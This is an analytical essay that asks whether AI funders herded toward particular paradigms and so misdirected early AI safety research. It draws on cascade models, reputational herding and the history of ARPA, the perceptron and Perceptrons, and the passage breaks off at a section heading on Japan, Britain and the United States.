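# Did Funders' Bets on AI Paradigms Misdirect AI Safety Research?

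## The claim, the kinds of AI it concerns, and who paid

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that tries to build machines able to do tasks that otherwise take human thought. Since the mid-1950s, a few large funders have paid for most AI research, at first foundations and military agencies, and later technology companies and their investors. Over the decades, these funders have favoured quite different ideas of how to build such machines. AI safety research, which is much younger, aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including by making them pursue the goals their makers intend. Safety researchers started before anyone had built the systems that worried them, so they had to guess how those systems would work internally.

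One criticism of the field joins these two histories. On this account funders of AI copied one another, safety researchers planned for whatever the funders were paying for, and much early safety work therefore dealt with systems that nobody went on to build. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Funders of AI herded: they chose a bet because others had chosen it, and gave their own evidence too little weight.
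2. Safety thinkers took their picture of future AI from the kind of AI that had money at the time.
3. That picture was wrong, and much of the work that relied on it did not transfer, meaning that it was of little use for the systems companies actually built.
4. A hedged portfolio, a set of grants of which some stay useful whichever kind of AI prevails, would have done better, and a funder can build one now.

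Each premise can be false even if the others are true. Funders may all have backed the same approach because the evidence for it was good, not because they were herding. Safety thinkers may have based their picture of future AI on philosophy or economics instead of funded AI projects, or tried to avoid having a picture at all. Burden (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom deliberately defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, without specifying how anyone would build it. A wrong picture may also do little damage if the work based on it applies to many kinds of machine. Even if the rest of the argument is true, hedging costs money that could have gone to the kind of AI that does arrive.

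The historical charge that funders' bets misdirected safety research is true only if herding, borrowed pictures and failed transfer all occurred. Someone who gives each a 70 percent chance, and treats them as independent, should give all three together about a 34 percent chance. The advice to hedge today rests on uncertainty about what comes next, not on any of these three conditions, so it could be good advice even if every past funder had chosen well.

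The complaint about herding is still current. Yann LeCun, whose research helped lay the foundations of modern neural networks, made it in a New York Times interview that NYU Courant's *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Warns the Tech Industry* (2026) dates to January 2026. DT Next's *An AI pioneer warns the tech ‘herd’ is marching* carries text in which he describes a "herd effect" where "everyone in Silicon Valley has to work on the same thing". LeCun had recently left Meta and was arguing for a different approach, so he was speaking as an advocate. He was also describing concentration, a large share of money on few approaches, which would look much the same from outside if companies had each studied the evidence independently and reached the same conclusion.

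### Rules, networks and brains

The argument depends on differences between paradigms. A paradigm is a shared approach to building AI, with its own methods, tools and standards of success. Each paradigm favours certain architectures, or ways a system can work internally. The features of an architecture that matter most for safety are where the knowledge is, where the goals are, and what a person can inspect. A program that decides whether to prescribe a drug for an infection can illustrate how much these vary between architectures.

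Symbolic AI applies explicit rules to human-readable symbols. In its purest form, the programmer writes down a goal, such as "infection gone and patient alive", and facts about what each drug does, and the program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. An expert system is a symbolic program that relies less on search and more on hand-written if-then rules taken from specialists. The standard example is MYCIN, which a Stanford team built in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* prints some of its rules in English.

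Suppose the laboratory reports a rod-shaped, gram-negative organism (one that does not hold a standard stain) that grows without oxygen. One MYCIN rule identifies this as bacteroides, with a certainty of 0.6 on a scale from −1 to +1. A second rule lists five drugs for bacteroides, with clindamycin and chloramphenicol at 0.99, erythromycin at 0.57, and tetracycline and carbenicillin below 0.3. If the patient has meningitis, a third rule excludes clindamycin and erythromycin with certainty 1, which leaves chloramphenicol at the top of the list if no other rules apply.

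All of MYCIN's medical knowledge sits in such rules and in the tables of terms they use. There were 200 rules in the version Shortliffe describes and almost 500 by 1978. The goal is also explicit. A consultation starts from the task of finding a therapy and works backwards to the rules that could establish the conclusion it needs, then to the facts those rules require. If a fact is missing, the program displays a question for the doctor. Reading 500 rules one by one is not enough to know what they will do in combination, but a specialist who thinks the meningitis rule is wrong can find it, read it and change it. In tests MYCIN did better than physicians, according to *eHealth and mHealth in Antimicrobial Stewardship*, though slow data entry, the lack of personal computers and ethical worries limited its use in practice.

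A neural network reaches the same decision by arithmetic. Each fact about the patient becomes a number: x₁ is 1 if the patient has meningitis and 0 otherwise, x₂ stands for age, and so on. A single unit multiplies every number by a connection strength, or weight, adds up the products and puts the sum through a fixed function f:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here b is a constant that training also sets. The outputs of one layer of units become the inputs of the next, and the last unit gives a number between 0 and 1 that the hospital can read as the strength of the case for prescribing clindamycin. Nobody writes the weights, which start out random and are then adjusted by a training program. The program runs the records of thousands of past patients through the network, measures how far each output is from the recorded answer, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that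 reduces the error. Deep learning is this procedure with many layers and large amounts of data and computing power.

The network's knowledge is spread across its weights. If enough of the recorded patients had meningitis, the network may have learned the pattern behind MYCIN's meningitis rule, but no single weight would contain it. The goal is harder to locate. Programmers write a goal of sorts, the measure of error, but they use it only during training. What remains afterwards is a tendency to produce outputs that would have scored well on old records. A network trained on what doctors prescribed learns to imitate doctors, including their mistakes, while one trained on who survived learns to predict survival. An engineer can print out every weight, but the printout has no labels to explain what the weights do.

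*Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017) describes a mid-1990s study that compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and send the others home with antibiotics. Neural networks were the most accurate. Another program, which learned readable rules from the same kind of data, learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. The pattern was real, because doctors considered asthmatics with pneumonia to be in great danger and treated them aggressively, often in intensive care, which lowered their death rate. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent home patients whom hospital care was keeping alive. The researchers decided that the neural networks were not safe to use on patients and chose logistic regression, a simpler statistical formula.

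Caruana's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that a later model, which people could read factor by factor, showed misleading patterns in the data for chest pain and heart disease, similar to the one for asthma. Caruana believes the 1990s network had learned these too, and that nobody noticed because the rule-learning program happened not to produce rules about them. Learning from data does not in itself make a model unreadable, since the asthma rule was learned from data and a doctor could spot it at a glance. The network was risky because its makers had to find its errors through another model.

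A large language model is a deep learning system that developers train to predict text and then train further to follow instructions and act. As Burden explains, the first stage produces a general model, which users can then direct with a prompt, a description of the task. A doctor can type in the case in ordinary words and ask for a recommendation. The knowledge is again in the weights, but it comes from an enormous body of text, which may well include textbooks that state the meningitis rule outright. The model's goals come from the prediction task, the further training, and the doctor's prompt, and these may not agree. The model can also write out its reasons in good English, and they look rather like a list of MYCIN's rules. But unlike those rules, which produced MYCIN's answer, the stated reasons may not match the computation behind the model's recommendation.

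Brain-inspired projects copy biology more closely, by simulating cells and their wiring or by building chips that signal in pulses as nerve cells do. The boundary is vague, since ordinary neural networks also began as a loose imitation of the brain. The most extreme version would be a working copy of one particular doctor's brain, which would prescribe whatever that doctor would. The copy would get its knowledge and goals from the doctor's wiring, without anyone having written or trained either. An engineer could examine the anatomy in full detail and still not know what it meant, but could ask the copy.

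Because of these differences, safety work could stop being applicable when the paradigm changes. A method for checking a hand-written goal for loopholes cannot be used on a network that contains no written goal. But an argument about what any system would do in pursuit of a goal may still apply.

### From 1956 to 2026

The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College that launched the field. The US Navy helped to pay for the perceptron, an early neural network. In the 1960s the US military, above all its Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), supported a handful of laboratories that mostly favoured symbolic AI. British and American support tightened in the early 1970s, although *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, disputes the usual story of a general collapse. Expert systems brought a boom in the early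 1980s and a bust at the end of the decade. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which became an early centre of safety work. From 2012 faster hardware let researchers train much deeper neural networks, which soon overtook rival methods. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the safety argument to a wide public in 2014. The transformer, a new network design, followed in 2017, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. By 2026 the largest technology companies were competing to build ever bigger data centres for such models.

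### Two pots of money

People who discuss what "funders" did tend to merge two groups, those who pay to build AI and those who pay to make it safe. The second group began much later and has far less to spend.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) totals corporate investment in AI worldwide. No comparable series exists for safety funding, so the figures below come from three different counts. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, one author's dataset of events and grants since 2005, covers the years to 2017. The 2019 estimate comes from *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, and the 2025 figure is the sum of the entries in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, an online digest of grant-makers.

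| Year | Corporate investment in AI | Money for AI safety | What the safety figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $14.6 billion | almost none | recorded grants |
| 2015 | $25.4 billion | $1.2 million | technical work, Open Philanthropy only |
| 2017 | $53.7 billion | $43.2 million | technical work, Open Philanthropy only |
| 2019 | $103.3 billion | about $40 million | donors in the effective altruism movement |
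| 2025 | $581.7 billion | about $550 million | eleven philanthropic funders |

These numbers give the builders roughly a thousand dollars in 2025 for every dollar of safety philanthropy. The ratio is crude. Stanford HAI's total includes mergers and share purchases, which can change who owns a company without paying for any research. It also leaves out much of what the largest companies spend directly. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX expect capital expenditure of up to $828 billion in 2026 on data centres, chips and other infrastructure. The Bulletin's safety figures are partly guesses, include some double counting, and omit what AI companies and governments spend on safety. Its entries for 2026 total about $1.8 billion, but a third of that rests on rough estimates for two funders, Longview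 Philanthropy and the OpenAI Foundation.

The government's share of funding is especially hard to estimate. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* says government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023. But the dataset itemises only about $335 million from all sources for 2024 to mid-2026, while the Bulletin reports that a single foundation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gave $400 million in 2025 alone, so the dataset has probably missed a good deal of philanthropic giving. Also, not all safety money pays for research. Of the roughly $764 million in grants that the dataset itemises, $326 million went to field-building, such as fellowships, funds and new institutions.

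The two pots of money have also overlapped. A single grant to OpenAI, an AI developer, made up $30 million of Open Philanthropy's $43.2 million in 2017.

The argument can make different claims about the funders of AI development and the funders of safety research. Premise 1, on herding, concerns those who paid for building AI. Safety grants can hardly have steered the safety thinking of the 2000s, because there were almost none, so any influence from funders in those years had to come indirectly, through the kind of AI that development money made prominent. Premise 4, on the hedged portfolio, concerns safety funders, mostly Coefficient Giving, which accounts for over 70 percent of the 2025 total. A safety funder's budget is so small compared with the builders' that it has little hope of deciding which architecture wins, and can at best prepare for more than one.

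## What herding is and how to recognise it

Premise 1 is a claim about why funders backed the same kinds of AI, so a list of who funded what cannot show whether it is true. *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001) says an investor herds if she would have made an investment but decides against it after learning that others stayed out, or if she would not have made it but does so after learning that others are investing. For an AI funder, the question is whether it would have backed expert systems, for example, without knowing that others were backing them.

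### Three things that look like herding

Funders may back the same approach because they independently reach the same judgement, as five agencies might after a new program beats its rivals on a public test. Bikhchandani and Sharma call this "spurious" herding and point out that it is efficient, while deliberate imitation often isn't.

Spending can also become concentrated because a single agency pays for most of a field's research and decides to favour one approach. The agency's grants are then closer to one decision than to many independent decisions that happen to match.

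Lock-in is the hardest case to distinguish from herding. The economist W. Brian Arthur analysed it in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), which considers technologies that improve as more people adopt them. An earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), sets out the mechanism. Two kinds of adopter arrive in random order, one preferring technology A and the other technology B, and each adoption makes the chosen technology more valuable to later adopters. Suppose those who prefer A value it at 10 and B at 8, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.5 to its value. Once B leads by more than four adopters, even people who prefer A choose B, and A never recovers. A chance run of early adopters who prefer B can therefore decide the outcome, even if B is the worse technology.

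In Arthur's model of lock-in, every adopter knows exactly what each option is worth, so nobody overlooks any evidence. A herding funder treats other people's choices as evidence of what works, whereas under lock-in those choices change what works. Lock-in effects are common in AI. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, note that many key ideas of deep learning date from the 1950s and 1980s but became practical at scale only in the 2010s, partly thanks to graphics chips developed for video games. Success then attracted investment, which paid for more data and computing infrastructure. A laboratory that picks neural networks because the chips, software and trained staff are already there is responding to real advantages.

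### Information cascades

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) independently explained how sensible people can make a mistake by copying one another.

When the model is applied to AI, funders choose one after another between symbolic AI and neural networks. One is the better bet, and at the outset each is equally likely to be. Each funder has a private signal, such as a report from its own advisers, that points to the better option 70 percent of the time. Funders can see what earlier funders chose but not their signals.

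The first funder follows its report, so the second can infer that report from the first funder's choice. If the second funder's own report agrees, it makes the same choice. If not, the two reports cancel out, the odds return to even, and we can assume that it follows its own. Two matching choices therefore mean two matching reports, and the odds that both are right are 0.7² to 0.3², or 0.49 to 0.09, which is a probability of about 84 percent.

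Now suppose the third funder's report favours the other option. It cancels one of the two earlier reports, but the remaining one still makes the popular option 70 percent likely to be the better one. The third funder therefore does best to ignore its own report and choose the popular option. The fourth funder learns nothing from that choice, because the third would have made it regardless of its report. The fourth is therefore in the same position and makes the same choice, as does every funder after it, which is called an information cascade.

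If the first two funders disagree, the count goes back to zero and the third starts afresh. A cascade begins as soon as one option leads by two. Each fresh pair of funders starts a correct cascade with probability 0.49, a wrong one with probability 0.09, and none with probability 0.42. With p for the reliability of a report, the chance that the eventual herd is wrong is

(1 − p)² / (p² + (1 − p)²) = 0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 15.5 percent.

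A cascade has started by the fourth funder 82 percent of the time, and by the tenth almost 99 percent of the time. If 25 funders instead wrote down their reports independently and someone counted them, the majority would be wrong less than 2 percent of the time. In a cascade, the choices of all 25 may reflect no more information than the first two funders had.

Joining is still rational for each funder, since a funder that relied on its own report would be wrong 30 percent of the time. But later funders are worse off, because they never see the reports left in the drawer. Banerjee calls this the "herd externality" and gives an extreme example. A hundred people choose between two restaurants, and general opinion slightly favours A, at 51 percent to 49. Ninety-nine of them have private tips that B is better, but the one with a tip for A chooses first. The second person's tip for B cancels the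 first person's tip for A, so she follows general opinion and goes to A, as does everyone behind her. So if AI funders herded, that would not mean they were foolish. A funder can make the best use of its evidence for its own purposes and still give it less weight than would be best for the field.

The 15.5 percent figure depends on the model's assumptions. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' version, undecided people toss a coin, which makes their choices less informative and raises the share of wrong herds to about 25 percent. Weaker evidence has a larger effect. If reports are right only 55 percent of the time, herds go wrong 40 percent of the time even without the coin toss, and early evidence about how to build a thinking machine may well have been that weak. The comparison with 25 independent reports is also a favourable case for independent choice. If all 25 funders consult the same five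 advisers, a majority of those five will be wrong 16 percent of the time, about as often as the herd.

A prestigious funder makes cascades worse. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that if the first person to choose is known to have slightly better information than the rest, the second defers immediately and so does everyone after. The whole field then relies on a single report, which in the example above is wrong nearly 30 percent of the time. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues mention an old remedy in their 2021 review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*. According to the Talmud, judges of the ancient Hebrew high court voted in order from most junior to most senior. For the history of AI, this means a dominant funder can set off herding as well as produce a pattern that resembles it.

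Cascades also break easily. Everyone in a cascade can work out how little evidence it rests on, so a single public result about as informative as one adviser's report can make funders consult their own evidence again. Bikhchandani and colleagues offer tonsillectomy as a likely case. Doctors removed the tonsils of millions of children without support from controlled studies. In 1938 the rate in some English regions was half the national average and in others three times as high, and only medical opinion accounted for the difference. The operation later became less common. They also suggest that scientific theories can spread through cascades, because even physicists can examine the evidence for only a few theories, so much depends on the reputation of a theory's first supporters.

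The cascade model seems to fit AI funding only partly. Professionals do sometimes behave as it predicts. The 2021 review by Bikhchandani and colleagues cites field experiments in which traders at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's wrong choices over their own signals. But people in the model can only choose yes or no, while a funder can reveal its doubts by making a small grant. According to the review, cascades do not form when choices vary smoothly with people's private evidence. Funders also talk and publish, and if they could see all of one another's evidence, they would eventually settle on the right option.

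Bikhchandani and Sharma describe a market in which each purchase raises the price to reflect the information it revealed. An investor with a bad report then finds the asset too expensive and stays out, so no cascade starts. A cascade can still start if investors are unsure how well informed the others are. The cascade model therefore describes an agency deciding whether to open a research programme, which has no market price, better than it describes people buying shares in AI companies.

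People may also copy less carefully than the model assumes. Eyster and Rabin, in *Rational and Naive Herding*, study followers who treat every earlier choice as a separate piece of evidence. A funder who does this after seeing twenty others make the same choice counts twenty pieces of evidence when there may be only two, so it is almost certain when it should be about 84 percent sure. Such a herd would be hard to break, because its members would weigh one contrary result against twenty supporting ones.

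### Herding to protect a reputation

People who decide on grants usually spend someone else's money, and their employers judge them on the results. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, argue that this alone can lead managers to mimic one another and ignore what they know. In Bikhchandani and Sharma's account of the model, nobody knows which managers are skilled, including the managers themselves. Skilled managers' information comes from the same underlying facts, so it tends to match even when it is misleading, whereas unskilled managers' information is only noise. When two managers agree, it therefore suggests that they are skilled, whether or not they turn out to be right.

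An example shows how strong the incentive to herd can be. In it, half of all grant officers are skilled. A skilled officer's signal is right 80 percent of the time, and two skilled officers always see the same signal. An unskilled officer's signal is as random as a coin toss. Two officers decide in turn whether to back a project, and their employers assume each decision reflects the officer's own signal. Once the outcome is known, the employers should revise their view of the second officer's skill as follows.

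| The second officer was | Chance of being skilled, if both decided alike | Chance of being skilled, if they differed |
|---|---|---|
| right | 65% | 53% |
| wrong | 46% | 13% |

When the second officer's signal contradicts the first officer's choice, the project is equally likely to succeed or fail. The second officer can expect a reputation of 33 percent from dissenting and 56 percent from going along. Even an officer who dissents and is right ends up with a lower reputation than one who goes along and is right. Moreno de Barreda (2011) describes the motive as "Share the blame" in *Reputational Herding*, a lecture on the model.

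In a cascade, a follower believes that the popular option is the better bet, and sharing evidence more fully would help. An officer protecting a reputation may privately think the popular option is no better than the alternative. That officer would need a different employer, or one who judges the quality of the reasoning instead of the outcome. Pay can create a similar incentive. Bikhchandani and Sharma describe contracts that penalise a manager for falling behind a benchmark, which give the manager a reason to hold whatever the benchmark holds.

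### Why variety runs short without copying

Funding can be too narrow even if no funder considers what others believe. Klinger and colleagues, who also measured how varied AI research has been, summarise three economic models of how this can happen. In Daron Acemoglu's (2011) model, researchers have strong incentives to work on the dominant technology, although society would gain from continued work on an alternative, because whoever does that work bears the whole cost and receives only part of the benefit. Hugo Hopenhayn and Francesco Squintani (2016) find that competitors crowd into the areas with the highest expected returns and take successes from one another, while other problems go unexplored. In Kevin Bryan and Jorge Lemus's (2017) model, where discoveries build on earlier ones, firms race to do the research that will bring returns soonest and neglect some research with larger benefits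 later on.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher asked in 1990 how a scientific community should divide its labour, and reached a more optimistic view of competition. Suppose exactly one of two approaches can work, A with probability 60 percent and B with 40 percent, and each research group on the workable approach has an even chance of solving the problem. If six groups want only the truth and each back the likelier approach, they all choose A, and the community succeeds 59 percent of the time. If they split three and three, it succeeds 87.5 percent of the time. Groups that want credit, and expect to share it with everyone on the winning side, spread out because each group's share shrinks as more groups choose A. They settle at four on A and two on B, which succeeds 86 percent of the time. That is still one group too many on A, so the crowding that Hopenhayn and Squintani describe remains, but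 in this case it only slightly lowers the chance of success.

Kevin Zollman, another philosopher, later simulated scientists who tested whichever of two methods they believed was better and shared their results. When everyone saw everyone's results, the group learned quickly, but an unlucky early run could persuade all of them to drop the better method. Nobody then collected the data that would have corrected the mistake. Groups whose members saw fewer of each other's results learned more slowly but were more often right. Stubbornness had the same effect, but stubborn scientists with few links could stay divided for a very long time. Sharing results can't correct the mistake once everyone has dropped an approach, because there is new evidence about it only if someone funds work on it.

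### When concentration is efficient

Kitcher's groups are small, and each has a fair chance by itself, but some approaches need a large investment before they show any results. If two methods each need $100 million to show anything, a funder who splits $120 million evenly between them gets two failures. Klinger and colleagues list high fixed costs among the ordinary reasons why technologies converge on one design. Deep learning looks like a good example.

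The need for scale is a serious but limited objection to seeing concentration as a mistake. It explains why a funder should place a few big bets instead of many small ones, but not why several funders, each able to pay for a full-sized attempt, should all choose the same approach. It also makes early evidence unreliable. A funder who tried small neural networks on 1970s computers and saw poor results had learned little about large ones, so dropping neural networks could be a reasonable response to the evidence and still be an error.

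### Four tests for the historical cases

Bikhchandani and Sharma warn that it may be impossible to tell imitation from independent agreement using market data, because trading records do not include traders' motives. Historians of AI have somewhat better evidence, because funders left reviews, memos and public justifications. Historians can ask four questions about that record.

1. **Did each funder have evidence of its own?** Trials it ran or reviewers it chose, before it committed money, count in favour of independent agreement. They count for less if every funder was asking the same handful of experts.

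2. **Did funders cite one another?** Here it matters what they cited. Another funder's results are evidence that anyone may use, while the bare fact that another funder has invested is what followers in a cascade go by. A funder may also point to a rival's spending because it fears losing a race. That fits Bikhchandani and Sharma's definition of herding, since the rival's choice changed the decision, but the funder need not have undervalued any evidence of its own.

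3. **Did they ignore contrary results?** A poor result that a funder had in its files and set aside, while others kept investing, is about the most direct sign of herding there is. What happens after a contrary result becomes public is also informative. A cascade of careful funders should give way to fairly modest news. Officers guarding their reputations will tend to wait until others leave. Under lock-in, funders may stay even when they agree that something else would have been better, because moving alone costs too much.

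4. **Did money move before or after results?** Money that arrives after a public success fits independent agreement, and money that arrives after other money, with no new results in between, fits herding. This test is only fair to followers. Someone has to pay before there are any results, and a first funder who does so has nobody to copy.

The reasons stated in such records are not fully reliable, because an officer who followed other funders would rarely write that down. What a funder knew at the time and what it did next are better evidence than its stated reasons.

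## Public money for symbolic AI and expert systems, 1956 to 1993

Two episodes come closest to supporting the charge that funders followed one another. In the 1960s, most American money for AI went to symbolic methods, while Frank Rosenblatt, who invented the perceptron, struggled to fund his research. In the 1980s, Japan, Britain and the United States all started large computing programmes within a few years of one another, during a boom in expert systems that ended badly.

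### One agency and a few laboratories

Early funding for AI was small and came from several sources. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the Dartmouth workshop, although one of the two officers who handled the request remained sceptical, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). IBM sent researchers to Dartmouth but soon lost enthusiasm, and an internal report of about 1960 argued strongly against broad support for AI. The Air Force and the Office of Naval Research (ONR) paid for the early programs of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, which proved theorems and solved puzzles by manipulating symbols. In the 1950s the Navy also supported both Rosenblatt and Marvin Minsky, who became the perceptron's best-known critic, as Haigh notes in Communications of the ACM.

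ARPA changed this after 1962, when it opened an office for computing research under J.C.R. Licklider, who considered AI a key to better military command systems. His office and its successors built up centres at MIT, Carnegie Tech (later Carnegie Mellon) and Stanford, and from 1966 at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) cites an estimate that ARPA provided about 75 percent of American AI funding in the ten years from 1964. Computers were expensive, so the favoured centres also had the advantage of better access to them. The group at SRI, which worked on neural networks before it became one of these centres, had no computer for simulations until 1964.

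Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that ARPA made these grants without formal competition and asked for no specific results. Licklider had taught at MIT, gave it a great deal of ARPA money, and later returned to run an ARPA-funded project. These ties were cosy, but ARPA wasn't herding, because there was no other funder of its size to copy.

Although public money was concentrated in ARPA, the agency sometimes funded more than one method. In 1971 it began a five-year programme on speech recognition, at $3 million a year, against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. One system it paid for at Carnegie Mellon used no rules of grammar and relied instead on statistics about which sounds and words tend to follow one another. The National Research Council quotes a later judgement that this approach was far out of step with AI thinking at Carnegie Mellon. The leading dictation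 software of the 1990s descended from that system.

### The perceptron and its critics

Rosenblatt and ONR presented the perceptron to the press in Washington in July 1958. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, reproduce itself and "be conscious of its existence". The demonstration showed only a simulated perceptron identifying whether a square was on the left or the right, which it did correctly in 97 of 100 trials.

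Rosenblatt's team then built a machine with a "retina" of 400 light-sensitive points. Fixed wires ran from the retina to 512 intermediate units, each receiving signals from at most 40 points, and adjustable connections ran from those units to eight output units. Training changed only the adjustable connections, so people call the perceptron a single-layer network. Rosenblatt proved that if any set of weights could do a task, the training procedure would find one in a finite number of steps.

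Researchers who favoured symbolic AI thought Rosenblatt was overselling neural networks, but his 1962 book listed fifteen unsolved problems, as Olazaran shows. They included how to train networks with more layers and how to separate a figure from its background, on which he said there had been almost no progress. In 1963 the editors of the most important early collection of AI papers left neural networks out because, they said, progress there was "barely discernible".

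Around this time, Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert decided to work out exactly what perceptrons could and could not do. Money was part of the reason. Minsky told Olazaran that neural network researchers wanted funds for bigger machines although they "didn't seem to be going anywhere". Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, admits to "some hostility" in the project and says part of the drive behind it came from seeing funds and effort "dissipated" on misleading applications.

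### What *Perceptrons* proved

Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969. The basic difficulty already appears with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and one output unit that should switch on when exactly one input is 1. Logicians call this function "exclusive or". The unit switches on if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights and t is a threshold. When both inputs are 0 the unit must stay off, so t cannot be negative. When only one input is 1 it must switch on, so w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than t. But then their sum is also greater than t, and the unit switches on when both inputs are 1, which is wrong. No weights can do the task, so no amount of training will find them.

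One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. It switches on only when both inputs are 1, and then subtracts 2 from the total that reaches the output unit. If w₁ and w₂ are both 1 and the threshold is 0.5, the output unit receives 1 when one input is on and 0 when both are. Specialists knew about the problem and this solution long before the book, and Olazaran quotes a 1961 review that discussed them.

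Minsky and Papert showed that single-layer perceptrons of any size run into similar trouble if each intermediate unit receives input from only a limited part of the retina. One of their proofs concerns connectedness, or whether the lit points form a single object. It uses a long figure in two pieces. A small change at either end joins the pieces, but making both changes leaves the figure in two pieces. If no intermediate unit covers both ends, the output unit can only add up separate scores for the left end, the right end and the middle. Suppose the original figure scores −1, and any score above 0 means "connected". Each change by itself has to produce the answer "connected", so each has to add more than 1. Both together then bring the score above 1, and the perceptron wrongly reports that the figure is connected.

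They also proved that a perceptron can tell whether the number of lit points is odd or even only if at least one intermediate unit is connected to every point on the retina. An ordinary computer can answer both questions with a short program, which made the perceptron look very bad next to symbolic AI.

Minsky and Papert proved nothing comparable about networks with several layers of adjustable weights. They offered an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" and called testing that judgement an important research problem. Papert later wrote that more than half the book was about surprising things perceptrons could do, but that the field took it as proof that neural networks were "universally bad".

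David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt, replied in 1970 that people are no better at these tasks. Nobody can see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots. He added that perceptron researchers had always treated the single-layer machine as a first step. Block was right about how little the theorems covered, but he could not point to a working method for training the larger networks.

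### Why Rosenblatt's money ran short

In interviews with Olazaran, people involved in the field placed the decline in neural network funding several years before *Perceptrons*, the book often said to have caused it. Marvin Denicoff, who managed AI grants at ONR, said the office had some $40,000 to $50,000 to offer when ARPA could give hundreds of thousands of dollars or even millions. Rosenblatt failed to get larger sums from ARPA and the National Science Foundation, and Denicoff was certain that this happened well before the book. He thought Rosenblatt was offering traditional science, without the practical benefits that attracted big grants.

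Richard O'Brien, who headed Rosenblatt's division at Cornell University, remembered it differently. He said at a memorial in 1971 that Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year until the Mansfield Amendment, a 1969 law that restricted military support for research. O'Brien was speaking much closer to the events, but Denicoff worked for the agency that funded the research. O'Brien's figure may also include money for Rosenblatt's other projects, on memory in rats and the search for planets around other stars. Neither man attributed the loss of funding to the book or said that one funder left because another had.

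There were also good scientific reasons for doubt. Marshall Yovits had been responsible for Rosenblatt's grant at ONR, and in an interview with Olazaran he still defended Rosenblatt against his critics at MIT. But he thought a large machine would have been "pointless" with the hardware of the time. Bernard Widrow, who ran a rival neural network project at Stanford, said his group "tried, and tried, and tried" to train networks with more than one adjustable layer and never succeeded. He moved to adaptive antennas, where the learning rule from his neural networks worked very well. Other engineers later used the rule in modems and to remove echoes from telephone lines.

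The SRI group got stuck on the same problem. Its leader, Charles Rosen, told Olazaran that by the mid-1960s research money was running out and each small advance was harder than the last. The group hired one of Minsky's former students, learned the programming language of symbolic AI, and spent one and a half to two years persuading ARPA to pay for a mobile robot called Shakey. Rosen recalled that the group's background in neural networks made the proposal harder to sell, because some of the people they had to convince disliked perceptrons.

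The argument about hardware was a good reason not to build a giant perceptron, but a weaker reason not to fund work on training methods. Papert mentions a network from the 1980s that learned "exclusive or" in 2,232 training steps. A computer of the late 1950s could have done that much arithmetic in minutes, so the field lacked the method rather than the hardware. No one knows whether more money would have produced the method sooner. Denicoff doubted it, and said he had often heard researchers insist that they needed just one more year and one more million dollars.

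Overall, it would be hard to call this herding among funders.

ONR had its own evidence, because it had funded the perceptron since the 1950s and had seen how it performed. Neither of its two officials cited another agency's choice as a reason for holding back. ARPA's funding came after results, since Newell and Simon's programs were running by 1957. The researchers who gave up had strong incentives to continue and had met the same obstacle in separate laboratories, so their agreement looks reasonable.

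The dominance of one funder explains more. Once ARPA supplied three-quarters of the money, researchers it turned down had almost nowhere else to seek a large grant. Its preferences therefore became the field's, and there was no other large funder to correct any mistakes it made.

Researchers did come closer to herding. Many accepted a theorem about single-layer neural networks and a guess about multilayer ones as a single result. Haigh points out in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM) that a leading 1983 textbook dismissed neural networks in two sentences. All eight people who wrote the AI textbooks he found from the 1970s had degrees from MIT or Stanford, so students elsewhere learned what ARPA's favoured centres taught.

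### The Mansfield Amendment and the Lighthill report

The Mansfield Amendment limited the Defense Department to basic research with a "direct and apparent" military use. Haigh dates the explicit ban on ARPA funding other work to a 1973 law. The National Research Council says that ARPA's AI money for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford hardly fell, but that the agency now wanted interim reports and more tangible results. ARPA also added "Defense" to its name, becoming DARPA.

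In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a sceptical report on AI for Britain's Science Research Council. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that the council commissioned it to justify withdrawing money from one controversial laboratory, at Edinburgh. The US Defense Department set up its own panel rather than simply following Britain, which would have been herding. The panel raised some of the same questions, and DARPA moved money out of robotics, which hurt SRI. The computer scientist Saul Amarel denied that Lighthill's report had any effect in the United States. Interest in the field did not collapse, since membership of the main American AI society rose from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 in mid-1978.

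### Japan, Britain and the United States

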